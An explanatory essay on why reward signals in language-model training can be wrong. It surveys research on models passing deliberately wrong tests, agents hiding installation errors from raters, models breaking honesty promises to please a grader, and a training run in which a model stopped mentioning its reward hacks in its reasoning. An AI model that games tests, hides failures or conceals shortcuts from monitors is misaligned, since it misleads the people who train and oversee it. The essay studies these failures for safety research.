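Unlike the water given to the mice, a language model's reward may be unreliable. Developers first train the model to predict text, then improve its answers with reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Its scores are the reward signal r̂. For coding and mathematics, the signal more often comes from an automatic *grader*, such as a set of unit tests. People can misjudge an answer, and a test can require the wrong result.

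Either the reward model or the language model could infer the true reward. The reward model estimates the quality of an answer from fallible ratings, while the language model may detect that a test is wrong. But the language model can still learn from a false reward after detecting that it is false.

### Disbelieving a reward and learning from it anyway

Much of this training uses policy gradient methods. For each answer the model writes, a simple version of the algorithm makes the adjustment

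change in parameters = η × (r̂ − average r̂) × ∇ ln π(answer | prompt)

The parameters are the numbers that determine what the network does, and π is the probability that the model gives this answer. ∇ ln π is the direction of change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes answers more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it.

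Suppose a coding task includes one wrong test, and the model tries the task ten times. Nine of its programs follow the specification, fail the test and score 0. The tenth produces the wrong output needed to pass the test and scores 1. The algorithm subtracts the average score, 0.1, from each score, then multiplies the adjustment for the tenth answer by 0.9 and the adjustments for the others by −0.1. This makes the wrong output more likely. The formula doesn't include the model's opinion of the test. If the model wrote "this test is wrong" before giving the tenth program, the update tends to make that remark more likely too, because it is part of the answer that scored 1.

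A learner that treats reward as evidence would first estimate how likely the test was to be right, and if it was certain the test was wrong, the score would not change its behaviour. A language model's doubt about the test can help only by changing what the model does. If all ten programs it writes follow the specification, they all score 0, so training makes no adjustment and does not reinforce the shortcut. But if the model takes the shortcut for any reason, the reward makes it more likely to take it again.

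Developers who want to discount a reward therefore have to do so before it enters the formula. In RLHF, the natural place to do this is the reward model.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A reward model normally treats each choice as a comparison of what actually happened, but someone rating an AI assistant may see only its final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a rater who sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the events s behind them. The rater judges by

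apparent return of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true return, and then chooses between two sets of observations by the Bradley–Terry rule. A reward model that ignores the rater's limited view learns the apparent return instead of G.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can report the error or hide it. Suppose a reported failure is worth −1 and a hidden one −2, because nobody will fix it. Hiding the error leaves an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried, an outcome worth 0. A rater who gives probability q to a hidden failure scores the empty log at −2q, so hiding the error scores higher than reporting it whenever q is below 0.5. In simulations of a similar case, the agent switched between hiding and reporting errors at exactly the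 level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where an agent looks better because raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

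They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the observations are deterministic and the policy that looks best is not the policy that is best. The proof is short. For any policy,

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

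If a reward model knew what raters believe when they see each log, it could use B as its observation model to try to correct for their limited view. But Lang and colleagues show that the ratings can still leave some of G undetermined. A change to the returns doesn't affect the ratings if it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. For instance, a log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide any errors. If raters think the two cases equally likely, true returns of 1 and 1 fit their choices exactly as well as returns of 9 for the assistant that was ready to hide errors and −7 for the one that was not. A learner that inferred the second pair would hide errors despite having a correct model of its raters.

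Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small cases, with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The standard method failed in all four. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one success to luck because the ratings left the answer ambiguous. They also prove that, without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

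Real raters do not hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that raters think in terms of a few features:

rating of o = sum over features of (believed strength in o) × (value of the feature)

Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and people approved. If the learner knew what they believed, it could credit their approval to grasping. But if the rater believes in every video that the hand is both near the ball and holding it, the learner can infer only the combined value of the two features. One video in which the rater sees the hand near the ball but clearly not holding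 it would let the learner separate them. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across observations vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained networks to supply the features, but their paper is entirely theoretical.

A rater's preferences also depend on how capable they expect the agent to be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers the quicker of two paths because they expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly. An agent that turns out to be less capable would have done better if the rater had preferred the longer, safer path. A study with human participants confirmed that such expectations change people's preferences.

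All these corrections assume that the rater has a settled preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly reversed people's choices between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Language models used as judges caught nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed over half when Wu removed it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one rating dataset received scores across the entire scale. It suggests asking people the same question twice to find items they have no stable opinion on.

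Wu also corrupted a reward model's training data and used the model to pick the best of several answers. At 50% corruption, its picks were no better than random. The earlier formula for noisy rewards predicts this if corrupting a choice means reversing it. The reward model's scores still kept rising, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

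### A Bayesian reward model for partial solutions

A *process reward model* scores a solution while it is still incomplete, by estimating the probability that it will end in a correct answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, published in October, divide the error in this score into two parts:

score − true chance of success = (score − chance for the model that supplied the training data) + (that chance − chance for the model now solving the problem)

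The first part comes from limited data and imperfect training. The second part tends to be positive because the training data often comes from a stronger model than the one that later has to finish the solutions.

Their method, BayesianPRM, gives one network M separate scoring heads. To see which heads deserve trust, it takes partial solutions for which N continuations are on record, K of them correct. Head m predicts a success rate rₘ and receives the weight

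weight of m ∝ (1/M) × [rₘᴷ × (1 − rₘ)ᴺ⁻ᴷ]^(1/β₁) × exp(−rₘ/β₂)

The factor 1/M is the prior. The bracket is proportional to the probability of the record if the head is right, so with β₁ = 1 the first two factors are ordinary Bayesian updating. The last factor shifts weight toward heads with lower scores to counteract the overestimation. The final score is the weighted average of the heads' scores.

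Suppose two heads predict 0.9 and 0.5, and two of four continuations were correct. The plain average of the predictions is 0.70. With β₁ = 1, the record of continuations lowers the weight of the head that predicted 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.11, which lowers the score to 0.55. With β₂ = 0.5, the pessimistic factor lowers the score further, to 0.52. A new problem has no record of continuations, so another network learns to predict the reliability weights from the partial solution.

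On four sets of problems that combine images and text, BayesianPRM had a lower *Brier score*, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, than a standard process reward model (0.173 versus 0.209). Qiao and colleagues then had a language model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward-model score.

| Method of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
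| One answer, no selection | 51.8% |
| Most common of 16 answers | 54.3% |
| Standard process reward model | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM, the best rival | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

Removing either the reliability weights or the pessimistic factor cost between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points on each set.

The gain in accuracy is modest, and the experiments selected answers from a finished model instead of training a new one. The method also weights the heads by how well they predict the record, which assumes the record is correct. If the checker that counted the K successes always accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, the heads that had learned to accept it too would get the most weight. The pessimistic factor would lower the resulting score as a precaution, much like planning for the worst plausible reward, but it provides no evidence about the checker.

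### Tests that contradict the task

A language model that solves coding tasks can often read both the tests and the specification, so it is in a better position than a process reward model to notice a mistake. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined what models do when the two conflict. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. In the *one-off* version, they changed the expected result of one test to a wrong one. In the *conflicting* version, they kept the correct test and added a second that contradicted it. They told the models to prioritize the specification and not to change the tests. A model could therefore pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate directly measures cheating.

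OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models' cheating rates depended heavily on their instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only told them to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. When the instructions also told them to look for flawed tests, stop and explain the flaw, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of these wrong tests when told to look for them, so its high cheating rate under the looser instructions was probably not a failure to understand the tests. A model can recognise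 that a test is wrong and still satisfy it, and training on test results rewards a model for satisfying tests.

Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but somewhat lowered honest performance. Letting models try again after a failure raised average cheating from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

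Developers could also use such flags to discount rewards the model doubts, by leaving the flagged tasks out of the training update. But they would have to check the flags, because otherwise a model could avoid being corrected by flagging every task that was hard for it.

These were the leading models of 2025, and evidence about later ones is mixed. In 2026, the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on one standard set-up. But according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

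### Does training make a model want reward?

A model that writes a program to satisfy a wrong test might be pursuing reward, or it might have a habit of making tests pass. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can't have both.

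He argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, the robot's network is mostly processing trash and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendency to find trash and put it away. Even if the robot later learns that the button delivers the reward, it has no reason to press it, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek reward. It also has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons and the trash would stay on the floor.

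Turner argues that training need not produce reward optimisers, because selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not pursue that above all else. Certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores very widely. The same reasoning would imply that any human learner must end up travelling across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

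Turner later limited the essay's claim to policy gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) describes the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms matter. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is, by construction, much closer to a reward optimiser. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes the plan with the most expected reward, would wirehead. The argument that capable agents would test their reward channel applies only to agents that pursue reward.

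Language models raise a different difficulty because, unlike the robot, they have already learned about graders and reward from text when this training begins. If a model reasons about what the grader wants and then scores well, the update will strengthen that reasoning, by the same mechanism that strengthened the robot's interest in trash. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. His basic point still holds, because whether a model comes to pursue reward depends on what training strengthens, not on how reinforcement learning is defined.

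It is hard to find out what a model pursues, because a model that wants reward and one that wants to do the task behave alike whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what models believe about their grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy reads that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy reads the reverse. The measure of *reward-seeking* is

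log-odds of the style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of the same style when users prefer it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to mention both parties because, in trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. When the researchers had trained a model to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party.

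One test compared versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other parties changed little. In another test, a model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

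| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version had also broken its promise about 87% of the time. Most of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model honest. It had learned during training to make its good behaviour depend on what it thought would score well. This is closer to the constitutive reading of reward than to the evidential one.

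It is unclear how general the result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test in December on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount or type of training may explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also mention signs of grader awareness in other models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found them in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

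Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that imperfect monitoring can lead training to favour a model that treats a safety rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what its author wanted. This can happen if breaking the rule raises the model's average reward even after the penalties for getting caught.

### Permission to take the shortcut

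Rewarding a model for cheating can also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes misaligned behaviour more common in situations unlike those in training. They interpret this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Consistent with this, they found that training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards increased the average shift in its behaviour toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points on tasks outside that training.

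The same study tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is permitted. The model still takes the shortcut and gets the reward, but the instruction may change what else the reward strengthens.

Suppose the model has two equally strong dispositions, one to follow instructions and one to get a high score whatever the instructions are. If the instructions forbid a rewarded shortcut, the first disposition leads the model to take it 5% of the time and the second 95%, so 95% of the rewarded shortcuts come from score-seeking. If the instructions permit the shortcut, the first disposition might lead the model to take it 90% of the time, with the second still at 95%. Only 51% of the rewarded shortcuts then come from score-seeking, so the reward barely favours score-seeking over following instructions.

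These numbers are only an illustration, and a real network is not a mixture of two such characters. A newer framework, *trait selection decomposition*, may let researchers measure such effects properly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces the framework, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

Instructions that allow a shortcut do not discount the reward for taking it, so the update is as large as before and the model still learns the shortcut. But the shortcut no longer conflicts with the instructions, which narrows the gap between the reward signal and the instructed behaviour. Developers then rely on the model to stop taking the shortcut when they withdraw permission. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

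### A penalty on the wrong text

Google measured the effect of a faulty reward channel while developing its Gemini 4 models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The penalty was meant to depend on whether the model took a shortcut, but the model could also reduce it by not writing about shortcuts.

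*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

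If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, and the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. That effect requires no intent to deceive and no knowledge of the penalty. Reasoning that mentioned a hack scored lower than reasoning that did not, so the training updates made such mentions less likely.

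The fault corrupted the reward and also made a second source of evidence, the model's reasoning, less informative. People read this reasoning to check whether the model's solution earned its reward legitimately, much as the house robot uses its camera to check its reward sensor. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
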